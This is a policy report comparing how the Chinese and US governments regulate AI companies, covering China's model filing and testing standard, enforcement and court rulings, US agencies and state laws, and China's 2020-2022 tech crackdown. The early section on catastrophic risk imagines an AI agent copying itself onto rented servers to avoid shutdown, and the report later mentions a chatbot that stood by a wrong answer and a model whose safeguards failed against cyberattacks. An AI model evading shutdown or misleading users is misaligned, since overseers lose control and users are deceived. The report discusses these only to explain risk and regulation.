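# How the Chinese and US governments differ in their capacity to regulate AI companies and their attention to AI catastrophic risk

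## How the two governments oversee AI companies

Nearly all the companies that build the world's most capable AI systems are based in the United States or China. China has binding national rules, which generally require a company to pass a security assessment and register its model with a regulator before it offers the public a chatbot or an image generator. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. The federal government relies on voluntary testing agreements, executive orders (the president's instructions to federal agencies) and older powers such as export controls, while California and New York have passed their own AI laws.

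A government's ability to regulate AI companies and its attention to catastrophic risk need separate measures, because it can have one without the other. It may hold great power over technology firms but use it mainly to police political speech, or it may worry openly about engineered pandemics but have no legal means of stopping the release of a model that would help someone start one. Differences in how the two governments oversee AI companies therefore don't establish that Beijing controls its companies and Washington does not, or that Beijing takes the dangers more seriously.

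### Catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass death or to a lasting loss of human control. It can arise from misuse, when people use a system to cause harm. For example, a chatbot might give a small group with little training step-by-step help in growing and spreading a dangerous virus. It can also arise from loss of control, when people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down a system. An AI agent might copy itself onto rented servers before its developer can switch it off, then earn money to rent more, without anyone intending harm.

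Regulators need different remedies for misuse and loss of control. A company can reduce misuse by training its model to refuse certain requests and by checking who its customers are. Loss of control could begin inside the company before any customer uses the model, in which case a rule that applies only at public launch would come too late.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) defines catastrophic events as exceptionally destructive ones that persistently affect many people over a wide area, with a minimum of dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. This threshold is low compared with the harm from a pandemic, and a bad explosion at a chemical plant could meet it. However, it has the advantage of fitting both the top tier of China's natural disaster relief plan and the definition in California's AI law.

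Officials also use the word "risk" for dangers that are not catastrophic. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) summarises an article on the threats from AI that China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, published in September 2026. Chen warned of "hostile forces" using AI against China's political and ideological security, and of deepfakes that spread political rumours. He also warned that American models make it easier to find and exploit software flaws. Only the last warning is close to catastrophic risk, and a count of official warnings about AI would not separate it from the others.

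### Capacity and attention

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. For AI it has four parts:

- legal authority, the right in law to demand something of a company;
- technical expertise, the ability to find out what a model can do;
- information about companies, such as what they are training and what their own tests found;
- power to compel, the means of making a company comply, whether by fines, a ban or the loss of government business.

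A government can have the expertise to judge an AI model without the authority to control its release. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a model named Kimi K3 and planned to make it open-weight by July 27. This means publishing the trained parameters, after which anyone can run or alter the model and nobody can recall it. Two government bodies tested Kimi K3 before that date: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which examines models but does not regulate them, and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Neither had authority over the model's release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on July 23, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. Its safeguards did not prevent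 it from attempting offensive operations.

Official attention is how far a government engages with a risk. It can be ranked in levels, each of which requires more of the government, the companies or both than the level below.

1. Speeches. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership body, that China should build early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI.
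2. Guidance. China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control among the risks of AI, and binds nobody.
3. Testing and funding. Since April 2024 the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons has tested Anthropic's models for help with nuclear and radiological weapons.
4. Binding rules. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, obliges large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it.
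5. Enforcement. An authority fines a company, blocks a release or shuts down a service because of the risk in question.

Governments regulate some AI risks more strictly than others. China has binding rules on what generative AI may produce, along with mandatory tests. But as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, those measures mainly target harmful content and ordinary security failures. Most of what Beijing has issued on catastrophic risk is guidance. Stricter requirements also don't guarantee better results, since a binding rule may achieve less than a good voluntary test if no one checks compliance.

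### Who does what in China

Political power in China comes from the Communist Party. Matt Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, places the party's commissions near the top. These committees of senior leaders give direction and approval but seldom work on the details of regulation. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission oversees internet policy. Xi used to chair it, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, does now. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, chairs a parallel commission for science and technology. Ministries and agencies below this level have issued almost all of China's AI regulations.

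The most important of them for AI companies is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also serves as the office of Cai's commission and so has close access to the top leadership. It has led the writing and enforcement of the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. It runs the registration and security assessment, known as filing, that public generative AI services must complete. Its director is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. This fits the agency's record, since Sheehan says it tested models mainly for political risk, or "content security", for most of the past five years. In roughly the last two years, it has also begun to consider AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and the hazards of AI agents.

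TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC and writes the technical standards that say how to test a model. It issues the Governance Framework, and it has recently set up a working group on AI safety that Sheehan expects to become a key part of how the Chinese state understands frontier risk. (A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time.)

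Other ministries also help shape AI policy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) co-signs the CAC's regulations, and its research institutes do much of the technical work behind them. One of these, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, examined fifteen code-writing models from Chinese developers in 2025 and rated two as high risk. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently asked the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, to coordinate AI policy across the government. No one announced this, and Sheehan cannot say how well the coordination works. The Ministry of Science and Technology drew up much of China's early AI strategy and now mostly advises the leadership and funds large projects.

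Chinese agencies with overlapping responsibilities issue some documents jointly. For example, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued China's guidelines on AI agents together on 8 May 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper.

Among the security services, the Ministry of Public Security polices cybercrime and the security of company networks, and the Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China abroad on AI but lacks the rank to direct any of the other bodies. Sheehan warns that outsiders can see little of how these bodies compete for authority, so their formal roles are only a partial guide to which would prevail in a dispute.

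### Who does what in the United States

The US Constitution divides authority over AI companies. Congress writes federal law and controls federal spending. The president directs the agencies, which can use only the powers that Congress or the Constitution has given them. A company that objects to an agency's action can sue, and a judge may block it. The states also pass their own laws.

Within the White House, the Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates the defence of networks and critical infrastructure. It had a large part in drafting a June 2026 executive order on frontier models and has tried to become the lead agency on the subject. The Office of Science and Technology Policy has worked mainly on promoting AI. Outside the White House, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the AI talks with China because they grew out of trade negotiations he was already running, although his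 department has little experience with AI.

The Commerce Department houses CAISI, which has the government's largest pool of experts in testing frontier models. CAISI can evaluate systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI under voluntary agreements. But the department also administers export controls, which are legally binding, and in June 2026 it used them to bar foreign nationals from accessing an Anthropic model.

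Two security agencies have their own technical expertise. The National Security Agency, the signals intelligence service inside the Defense Department, attacks and defends computer networks and has more influence in Washington than the other agencies in this field. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and, together with its National Nuclear Security Administration, is the only part of the government that has regularly run classified evaluations of frontier models.

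The states have gone further than Congress in writing rules. Besides the safety plan, California's law requires developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that same month, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding state laws generally takes an act of Congress.

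### The expertise–authority gap

In both countries, many agencies oversee AI companies and none is clearly in charge. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), a June briefing on the coming US–China talks, describes an underlying expertise–authority gap, in which the people who know how to evaluate frontier models often lack power over companies and the people with power often cannot evaluate the models. The briefing divides the work of governing frontier AI into five functions, which no agency in either country combines: technical evaluation, national-security review, handling the consequences for industry, diplomacy and political authorisation.

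In the US, AI expertise and legal powers are divided between CAISI and the security agencies. CAISI has working relationships with the leading developers and knows how to interpret benchmark results and unexpected capabilities. It can make recommendations, but it does not issue licences, and companies may decline to take part. The security agencies have legal powers and access to secrets, but they specialise in assessing adversaries and network weaknesses, while frontier models also raise questions about biology and the models' own behaviour. No agency is clearly responsible for deciding when a model's capabilities should trigger a government review before release. The June 2026 order began to set up a classified testing process, which is voluntary and mainly covers cyber risks.

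Authority over AI companies is easier to identify in China, where the CAC can refuse clearance to a generative AI service. But expertise in frontier risk is mostly outside the CAC, in institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which can study models but cannot set national-security priorities. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which foreigners sometimes mistake for China's equivalent of CAISI, is a network of such institutions and does no testing itself. The Asia Society analysts also see no sign that Chinese evaluators work as closely with developers as CAISI does, or that they have channels to the security services for testing models under classified conditions. They call this fragmentation deliberate, saying that Xi has divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders, which lets their agencies check one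 another.

The briefing was meant to explain why talks between the governments might stall, and it uses one phrase for two different shortages. The US government has people who can evaluate models, but no statute behind their work. China's regulator, the CAC, already requires companies to have their models tested, but most of that testing looks for political content. Congress could close much of the American gap by passing a law, if it could agree on one. The Chinese gap looks smaller because the CAC could add dangerous capabilities to its existing tests, but it would still need people able to run those tests well and companies willing to show them unreleased models. Sheehan's account of TC260's new working group suggests that work on the standards, at least, has begun.

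### The companies and the distance between them

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the field and are based in California, though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Of the main Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are in Beijing, while DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, are in Hangzhou. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. The US count is narrow, since Meta and SpaceXAI also had highly ranked models by September 2026. But if the contrast is roughly right, an American regulator could cover the frontier by watching a few companies, while a Chinese regulator would have to keep up with a field whose leaders change.

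Chinese models trail American ones by something like four to eight months, depending on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models ran seven months behind on average over that period, and the gap varied between four months and fourteen. Tests from 2026 give these figures:

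| Chinese model | Tester | Lag behind US models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | about 8 months, across five subject areas |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | CAISI (2026) | about 6 months: a June release on a par with a December one |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, July 2026 | 5 months, on short hacking tasks |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | UK AISI, July 2026 | 4 months, on the same tasks |

In 2025, UK AISI measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models, so the gap has shrunk on short hacking tasks. Chinese models compare less well on harder tests. When UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 41 real software flaws to exploit, the model never gained full control of the target program. The strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 on average.

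Model rankings change faster than these studies can track. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's benchmark index in July 2026, and ABC News reported in mid-September that it had dropped to ninth. According to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026), an article in a South Korean technology newspaper, its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was fourth by late October, three points behind the best American model. Chinese models still trail by some months, so a dangerous new capability will probably appear in an American model first. The US government would then have to deal with it unprepared, while the Chinese government would usually have a little time to watch.

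### Four questions for every case

Licences, export bans, court rulings and summit communiqués are hard to compare directly. The same four questions can be put to each of them.

1. What power did the government use? It might be a licence requirement, an export rule, the threat of a lost contract or no more than a request.
2. Whose expertise did it rely on? Officials may have tested the model themselves, taken the company's word or acted without any technical assessment.
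3. Which risk did it have in mind? Strong action against a company over political content or market power is evidence of capacity, and says little about attention to catastrophe.
4. What effect did it have on what companies did? They may have delayed a release, withdrawn a product or changed how they test their models, or they may have filed some paperwork and carried on as before.

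## China's filing and security assessment for public AI services

In China, a newly trained chatbot needs a filing number from the CAC before it can go online. The CAC can withhold the number, so the procedure works much like a licence, even though the term "filing" (*bei'an*) implies little more than notifying the authorities.

### From finished model to public launch

The procedure grew out of three regulations. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, starts with the rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. If a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", meaning roughly that it could sway what many people think or bring them to act together, its provider has to enter the algorithm in the algorithm registry and carry out a security assessment. In January 2023 the rules on deepfakes and other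 synthetic media extended registration to tools that generate text, voices and images, and to the companies that supply the technology behind them.

The CAC and six other bodies issued the third regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in 2023, and it took effect that August. Zhang and colleagues explain that Article 17 requires services with the same power over public opinion to file. Under Article 4, the provider has to show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commerce, respects people's rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable.

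For a company in Hangzhou with a newly trained chatbot, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The company writes banks of test questions, runs the model on them and puts the results in a self-assessment. It may hire an outside evaluator.
2. It applies to the cyberspace office of its own province, Zhejiang.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents, tries out the service and passes the application to the CAC in Beijing.
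4. If the CAC approves, it adds the service to a public list and issues a filing number.
5. The company launches the chatbot and displays the model's name and number in the app or on its product page. After any important update, it has to assess the model again.

An app that merely calls a model someone else has already filed only has to be registered with the local office. A travel company that builds an assistant on Alibaba's Qwen therefore doesn't have to repeat Alibaba's tests, and national reviewers can concentrate on the models.

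### What the tests measure

The current test rules are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It builds on TC260-003, a technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the full standard in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" marks the standard as recommended, not mandatory, but applicants have good reason to follow it because its stated purpose is to support filing.

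Much of the expertise behind the standard came from the companies it covers. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft it, alongside universities, the national computer emergency response team and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups:

- violations of "socialist core values" (eight types), which include inciting subversion, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or pornography;
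- discrimination (nine), for example by ethnicity, sex, age or occupation;
- commercial violations (five), such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets;
- violations of other people's rights (seven), from defamation and loss of privacy to endangering someone's health;
- failures in sensitive services such as medical advice (two), where an answer is grossly inaccurate or of no help to the user.

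Testing starts with the training data. The company samples every source before collecting from it, and must exclude any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After the company filters the data, people check at least 4,000 items of each kind (such as text or images), and at least 96 per cent must be free of such content. An automated check covers at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 per cent of what it checks must pass.

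The company then tests the model's answers in three ways.

| Test | Size of question bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers free of all 31 risks? | at least 2,000 | at least 1,000 checked by people and at least 1,000 by software | at least 90% clean in each check |
| Does the model refuse what it should refuse? | at least 500 | at least 300 | at least 95% refused |
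| Does it answer what it should answer? | at least 500 | at least 300 | at most 5% refused |

The 90 per cent mark is in the main text of the standard, while the other figures in the table come from an appendix marked "for reference". The third test exists to stop a model from passing by refusing anything remotely sensitive. Its questions must cover China's political system, history, beliefs and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot that refuses to answer whenever someone mentions politics would fail.

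Suppose the Hangzhou company draws 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000, and human reviewers find at least one of the 31 risks in 60 of the answers. The model passes this check because 94 per cent of its answers are clean and the minimum is 90 per cent. The software check, on another draw of 1,000, flags 110 answers. Only 89 per cent are clean, so the model fails, because it must pass both checks. The company adjusts the model and tests it again. In the refusal tests, the model must refuse at least 285 of 300 forbidden questions and no more than 15 of 300 permitted ones.

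The pass mark is an average over very different harms. Suppose the company put 20 questions about growing a dangerous virus into its bank of 2,000. A random draw of 1,000 would contain about ten of them, and the model could answer all ten with working instructions and lose only one percentage point. The refusal test is stricter but still allows 15 failures in 300. An average makes sense for insults or libel, where each bad answer does limited damage, but one good set of instructions for growing a pandemic virus might be enough to cause a pandemic.

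### How many services have filed

The latest official count comes from a notice that the CAC published on 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing and 955 apps or functions had completed local registration. The CAC approved 133 of those services in September and October, including three that run directly on a phone.

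The pace of filings is rising. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported 748 filed services at the end of 2025, after 446 new filings that year. Another 497 followed in the first ten months of 2026. Foreign companies follow the same procedure. In November 2026, Apple completed a filing that extended its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

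These numbers show that the requirement hasn't stopped new products from launching. They aren't enough to judge how demanding the review is, because the CAC's notice counts approvals but omits refusals and withdrawn applications.

### What the procedure leaves out

The Interim Measures don't apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The national standard has the same limit because it defines a generative AI service as one provided "to the public". A laboratory could therefore train a model far more capable than any on the market and use it in its own research for months without filing anything.

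In April 2026, MIIT and nine other institutions issued ethics review measures that cover part of this gap because they extend to research. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a newsletter from a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, reports that universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before they proceed, and that certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. But the organisation conducts the first review itself or chooses a service centre to do it, and in April the detailed standards for assessing risk had not yet been written.

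The standard also omits most testing for dangerous capabilities. None of its 31 risk types mentions biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or loss of human control, although Chinese guidance documents discuss both. A reviewer could perhaps count instructions for making a nerve agent as promoting terrorism or endangering health, but the standard has no test of how much a model would help someone make one. Its security clauses require a company to protect the model from users by looking for backdoors and watching for attacks, but these checks do little to measure what people could do with the model.

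In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk, Ng pointed out that the February 2024 document, which preceded the national standard, told providers to pay attention to deception, self-replication, self-modification and misuse for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. It set no concrete tests for them, and the May 2024 first draft of the standard dropped the long-term risks. Ng thought regulators could simply ask developers to add such tests to the self-assessment they already submit, but the final standard, issued in 2025, doesn't require them.

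### Enforcement after launch

Since September 2025 the CAC has put much of its effort into labelling. The labelling measures that took effect that month, along with a mandatory national standard, require visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. According to Mills (2026), *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, the labels must remain on downloaded content, and platforms must check files for hidden labels and put warnings on anything they suspect is synthetic.

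The CAC published a first batch of cases against platforms on 12 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*). On 28 April it took action against ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and one of China's largest AI developers, after finding that three of its products did not label AI-generated content effectively. The products were Jianying, a video editor known abroad as CapCut; Maoxiang, an app for creating virtual characters; and Jimeng, a platform for generating media (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*).

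The platforms faced modest consequences. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) lists regulatory inquiries, correction orders, warnings and penalties for the individuals responsible. ByteDance had to change how its products label content. Ordinary users fared worse. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that the authorities had removed more than 98,000 social media accounts by May for posting unlabelled AI content.

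A wider campaign against the abuse of AI applications ran through the summer. Its first stage dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, according to the law firm 植德律师事务所's monthly digest, *人工智能月刊* (2026). The second stage focused on false information, violent and vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, according to 人民网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). Officials told the companies behind four of the country's best-known chatbots (ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Wenxin) to inspect themselves and get better at blocking content harmful to children.

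The official totals for this campaign should be treated with some caution. 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026) reported in September that regulators had removed 5.61 million items since the campaign began, while the law firm's July digest gives more than 6 million for the first stage alone. Both figures count deleted content and do not measure how any model responds to a dangerous request.

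The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised the maximum fine the CAC can impose for serious breaches to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million), according to Mills. That is the same order of magnitude as the $1 million per violation in California's SB 53, and a small amount for a company like ByteDance. Suspension is the greater threat. Asia Society's 2023 analysis *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn* notes that the recommendation-algorithm rules already allowed the authorities to suspend a service over severe or uncorrected violations.

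### Who pays when AI causes harm

Users can also sue a provider whose service has passed its security assessment. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion on AI disputes. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* explains that the opinion creates no new law but carries considerable weight in practice because it guides every court in applying the existing codes.

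Chinese law has three standards of liability. Under ordinary fault liability, the injured person generally has to prove that the defendant was at fault. Under presumed fault, the defendant has to prove that it wasn't. Under no-fault liability, the defendant pays even if it was careful. The court made ordinary fault the default for AI unless a statute provides otherwise, explaining that heavier liability could discourage innovation while the technology and the industry are still young. Judges are to consider the system's autonomy and transparency, the risks it posed, what the company did to prevent harm and whether the company could have foreseen the danger.

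AI in a physical product is treated differently. 法治网's *规则转译* (2026) points out that self-driving cars come under product liability because they can injure people directly. For chatbots, the opinion adds a duty to act on notice. If someone tells a provider that its model is generating defamatory claims about them, the provider is liable for the damage unless it promptly stops the claims. *以人为本智能向善* (2026), an article in the courts' newspaper 人民法院报, adds that courts may find open-source developers not liable if they give their code away free and have disclosed its functions and security risks.

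The Hangzhou Internet Court applied the fault standard in a case recounted by Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG. In June 2025, a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and got the wrong address for a campus. The chatbot maintained that it was right, promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that the user sue. He did, and the court dismissed the claim. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the company had met its duty of care by using accuracy measures common in the industry and warning users that answers might be wrong.

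That reasoning is sensible for a wrong address but creates a problem for catastrophic risk. If a court judges care by common industry practice, and few Chinese developers test whether their models help with biological weapons, a developer that skipped such tests could argue that it had been as careful as everyone else. A claimant could also sue only after the catastrophe, and the company could probably pay for only a small fraction of the damage.

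### Is enforcement lenient?

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that China's AI rules mainly signal Beijing's support for AI growth and coordinate the companies and agencies expected to achieve it. In her account, the rules give the Chinese public little protection, and observers have misread them as a brake on the industry. This strategic leniency gives Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European rivals, but it also means that regulation lags behind the technology, which could let accidents escalate into disasters.

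The court's opinion supports her reading, since it cites the protection of a young industry as a reason for fault liability. So does the court's annual report in March, which mentioned allowing a "margin for error" in technological innovation (Dang 2026, *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*). Regulators have also softened rules between draft and final text. The December 2025 draft on AI companions would have required providers to have a person take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal. Concordia AI found that the final version, in force since July 2026, requires only "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. It also exempts tutoring bots and productivity assistants. CSET doubts that the stricter parts of the national standard are enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their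 models.

Chinese regulators and courts have also been strict with AI companies in some respects. The companion rules became tougher to protect children, banning virtual partners for minors and requiring parental consent for users under 14. An official campaign dealt with 14,000 products in its first stage. 人民法院报's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an account of how the court drafted its opinion, quotes members of the court's adjudication committee who wanted to restrain developers' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety. It also mentions a case in which a court held a provider liable after its model invented criminal charges against someone.

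Light penalties may mean that the CAC is reluctant to hurt a national champion, or equally that a summons is enough, because a company that needs the regulator's approval for its next product will fix its labels within days. Beijing's 2020–2022 crackdown was very costly for Chinese technology companies, so executives have reason to take a warning seriously.

Angela Zhang's thesis seems to hold best in a narrower form, in which the state is strict about political content, deception and children but imposes few rules that would raise the cost of building better models. Dangerous-capability tests and limits on internal research would raise that cost, so her argument may help explain why the filing system lacks them. The CAC may still be able to impose them.

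### The comprehensive AI law

China still has no national AI law, although the government announced plans for one in June 2023. By the time of Ng's talk in 2024, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and a group led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law had each written a draft. Both drafts included special requirements for AI systems above a certain size and exemptions for open-source AI. A senior official of the national legislature suggested that he preferred flexible use of existing rules and local trials.

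In April 2026, scholars at Nanjing University proposed a much shorter, 13-page "basic law" that would set principles and leave the details to later regulations. It would classify AI as high-risk if its capacity for automated decisions or mass dissemination might trigger systemic harm. That month, as Concordia AI noted, two articles in state media opposed a unified law, arguing that conditions weren't ripe and that a statute would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology.

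The government has since favored legislation. 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, said at a press conference on 3 November that China would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law. In March, the justice minister had promised only to speed up research on legislation. Wang also mentioned separate laws on data, computing power and algorithms, and safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI. If "whole life cycle" includes training and internal use, the new rules could apply to models before their developers seek a filing number. The article gives no date for a draft.

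## China's 2020–2022 campaign against its technology companies

In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted what would have been the world's largest share sale. Over the next twenty months, they fined the country's biggest online retailer and its main ride-hailing company, and closed most of the private tutoring industry. People who believe that Beijing can make any company, including an AI company, do what it wants usually cite this campaign.

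| Target | Who acted | Legal basis | Time to take effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group (payments and loans) | Shanghai Stock Exchange, after four financial regulators summoned Ant's leaders | The exchange's listing rules | One day from summons to halt | $34.5 billion share sale lost |
| Alibaba (online shopping) | State Administration for Market Regulation | Anti-Monopoly Law | 107 days from the start of the investigation to the fine | 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) |
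| Didi (ride-hailing) | CAC | Cybersecurity review rules, then three laws on networks and data | Just over a year from the start of the review to the fine | 8.0 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) |
| Private tutoring | The central offices of the Communist Party and the cabinet | A joint policy document | Same day, with about five months for companies to become non-profits | No fine, but the three largest companies lost 109 billion yuan ($17 billion) in market value |

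### Ant Group

Ant, an affiliate of Alibaba, planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. In late October its founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech criticising China's financial regulation. On 2 November the central bank and the regulators of banking, securities and foreign exchange summoned Ma and two other executives (Pandaily, *Shanghai and Hong Kong Halt Ant Group's IPO*, 2020). Caixin Global (2020) reported that draft rules limiting leverage in online lending came out the same day.

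The exchange suspended the listing on 3 November. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cited the summons and a change in the regulatory environment, which meant Ant might no longer qualify to list. Because Ant needed permission to sell its shares, the authorities could stop the sale by withholding it, without proving that the company had broken a law.

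The central bank had worried about Ant for some time. Angela Zhang told The Wire China that scandals at two other private financial groups had taught the bank that concentrated ownership and opaque management lead to serious misconduct, and Ma controlled Ant. The bank had been tightening the rules for financial technology companies since 2018, and it wanted companies like Ant to risk more of their own money when they lent. Ant responded by rebranding itself as a technology company and hurrying towards a listing that valued it at about $320 billion, more than JP Morgan.

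### Alibaba

On 24 December 2020 the market regulator announced in one sentence that it was investigating Alibaba for making merchants choose between its platform and its rivals'. Alibaba's shares fell more than 13 per cent the next trading day, wiping out over $100 billion in market value, according to Zhang's interview in Hendrix's *How China Regulates Tech* (2024). In April 2021 the regulator fined Alibaba less than a thirtieth of that amount, and the shares rose 7 per cent on the news. Zhang thinks the regulator meant to damage Alibaba's reputation, because it had not made surprise announcements of this kind before.

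The regulator set the fine at 4 per cent of Alibaba's 2019 sales in China, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Alibaba waived its rights to contest the findings and to ask for a hearing, and Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba* notes that the decision came only four days after the regulator presented its objections. A letter of "administrative guidance" accompanied the fine and, according to Slaughter and May, required the company to confirm its compliance for three years.

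### Didi

Didi listed in New York at the end of June 2021, although Chinese regulators had advised against it. Two days later the CAC opened a cybersecurity review, and it ordered app stores to remove Didi's apps, as TechNode (2022) reported. By the end of the year Didi had announced it would leave the New York exchange.

The CAC published its findings in July 2022, and Webster (2022) translated them in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe 'Despicable' Data Abuses*. The agency listed 16 violations, including illegally collecting nearly 12 million screenshots from users' phones and excessively collecting 107 million facial recognition records. It also accused Didi of threatening national security, but kept those findings secret.

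Two of the three laws behind the fine, on data security and personal information, took effect only after the review had begun. The CAC justified using them by saying that the violations, which dated back to 2015, had continued. The fine exceeded 4 per cent of Didi's annual revenue, close to the 5 per cent maximum under the personal information law, according to Morgan Lewis (2022). The CAC also fined the chief executive and the president 1 million yuan each.

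### Private tutoring

The order against tutoring companies came from above the regulators, from the offices that serve the Communist Party's leadership and the cabinet. Their *Opinions on Further Easing the Burden of Homework and Off-campus Training* (2021) barred new companies from teaching school subjects to children in compulsory education. Existing companies had to become non-profits and could no longer raise money on the stock market, take foreign capital, or teach those subjects at weekends or in school holidays.

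The law firm Akin Gump pointed out that the document was not an enforcement measure and specified no penalties, but local officials enforced it anyway. By early 2022 the number of tutoring businesses with physical premises had fallen from 124,000 to 9,728, and the number of online ones from 263 to 34, according to *Number of tutoring institutions plummets* (Zou, 2022). *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the ban reduced job openings by more than three million in four months.

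The government found it much harder to stop the tutoring itself. In *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) surveyed households and compared cities where officials enforced the policy more and less intensely. They found that the policy raised enrolment in private tutoring and spending on it, because families switched from classes to individual tutors. The poorest quarter of families could not afford to switch, and their children's results got worse. Another household survey, reported by Caixin Global (2024), found that participation in academic tutoring fell overall while rich families paid for underground lessons. The surveys differ on whether tutoring rose or fell overall, but in both, families with money got around the ban.

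### Why enforcement swings

Angela Zhang's book *High Wire* (2024) describes China's regulation of its technology companies as a pyramid, with the country's leaders at the top, regulators in the middle, and companies and the public at the bottom. Officials answer to the people above them, so they watch for signs of what the leadership wants.

For most of the 2010s, China's leadership wanted technology companies to grow. Regulators let problems build up because they risked appearing to obstruct national policy if they went after Alibaba. Companies encouraged this leniency by lobbying. The founder of Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, submitted more than 50 proposals to the national legislature over the years. In *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, a Project Syndicate interview published in The Strategist, Zhang says the authorities let Alibaba and Tencent buy other companies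 for over a decade with little scrutiny.

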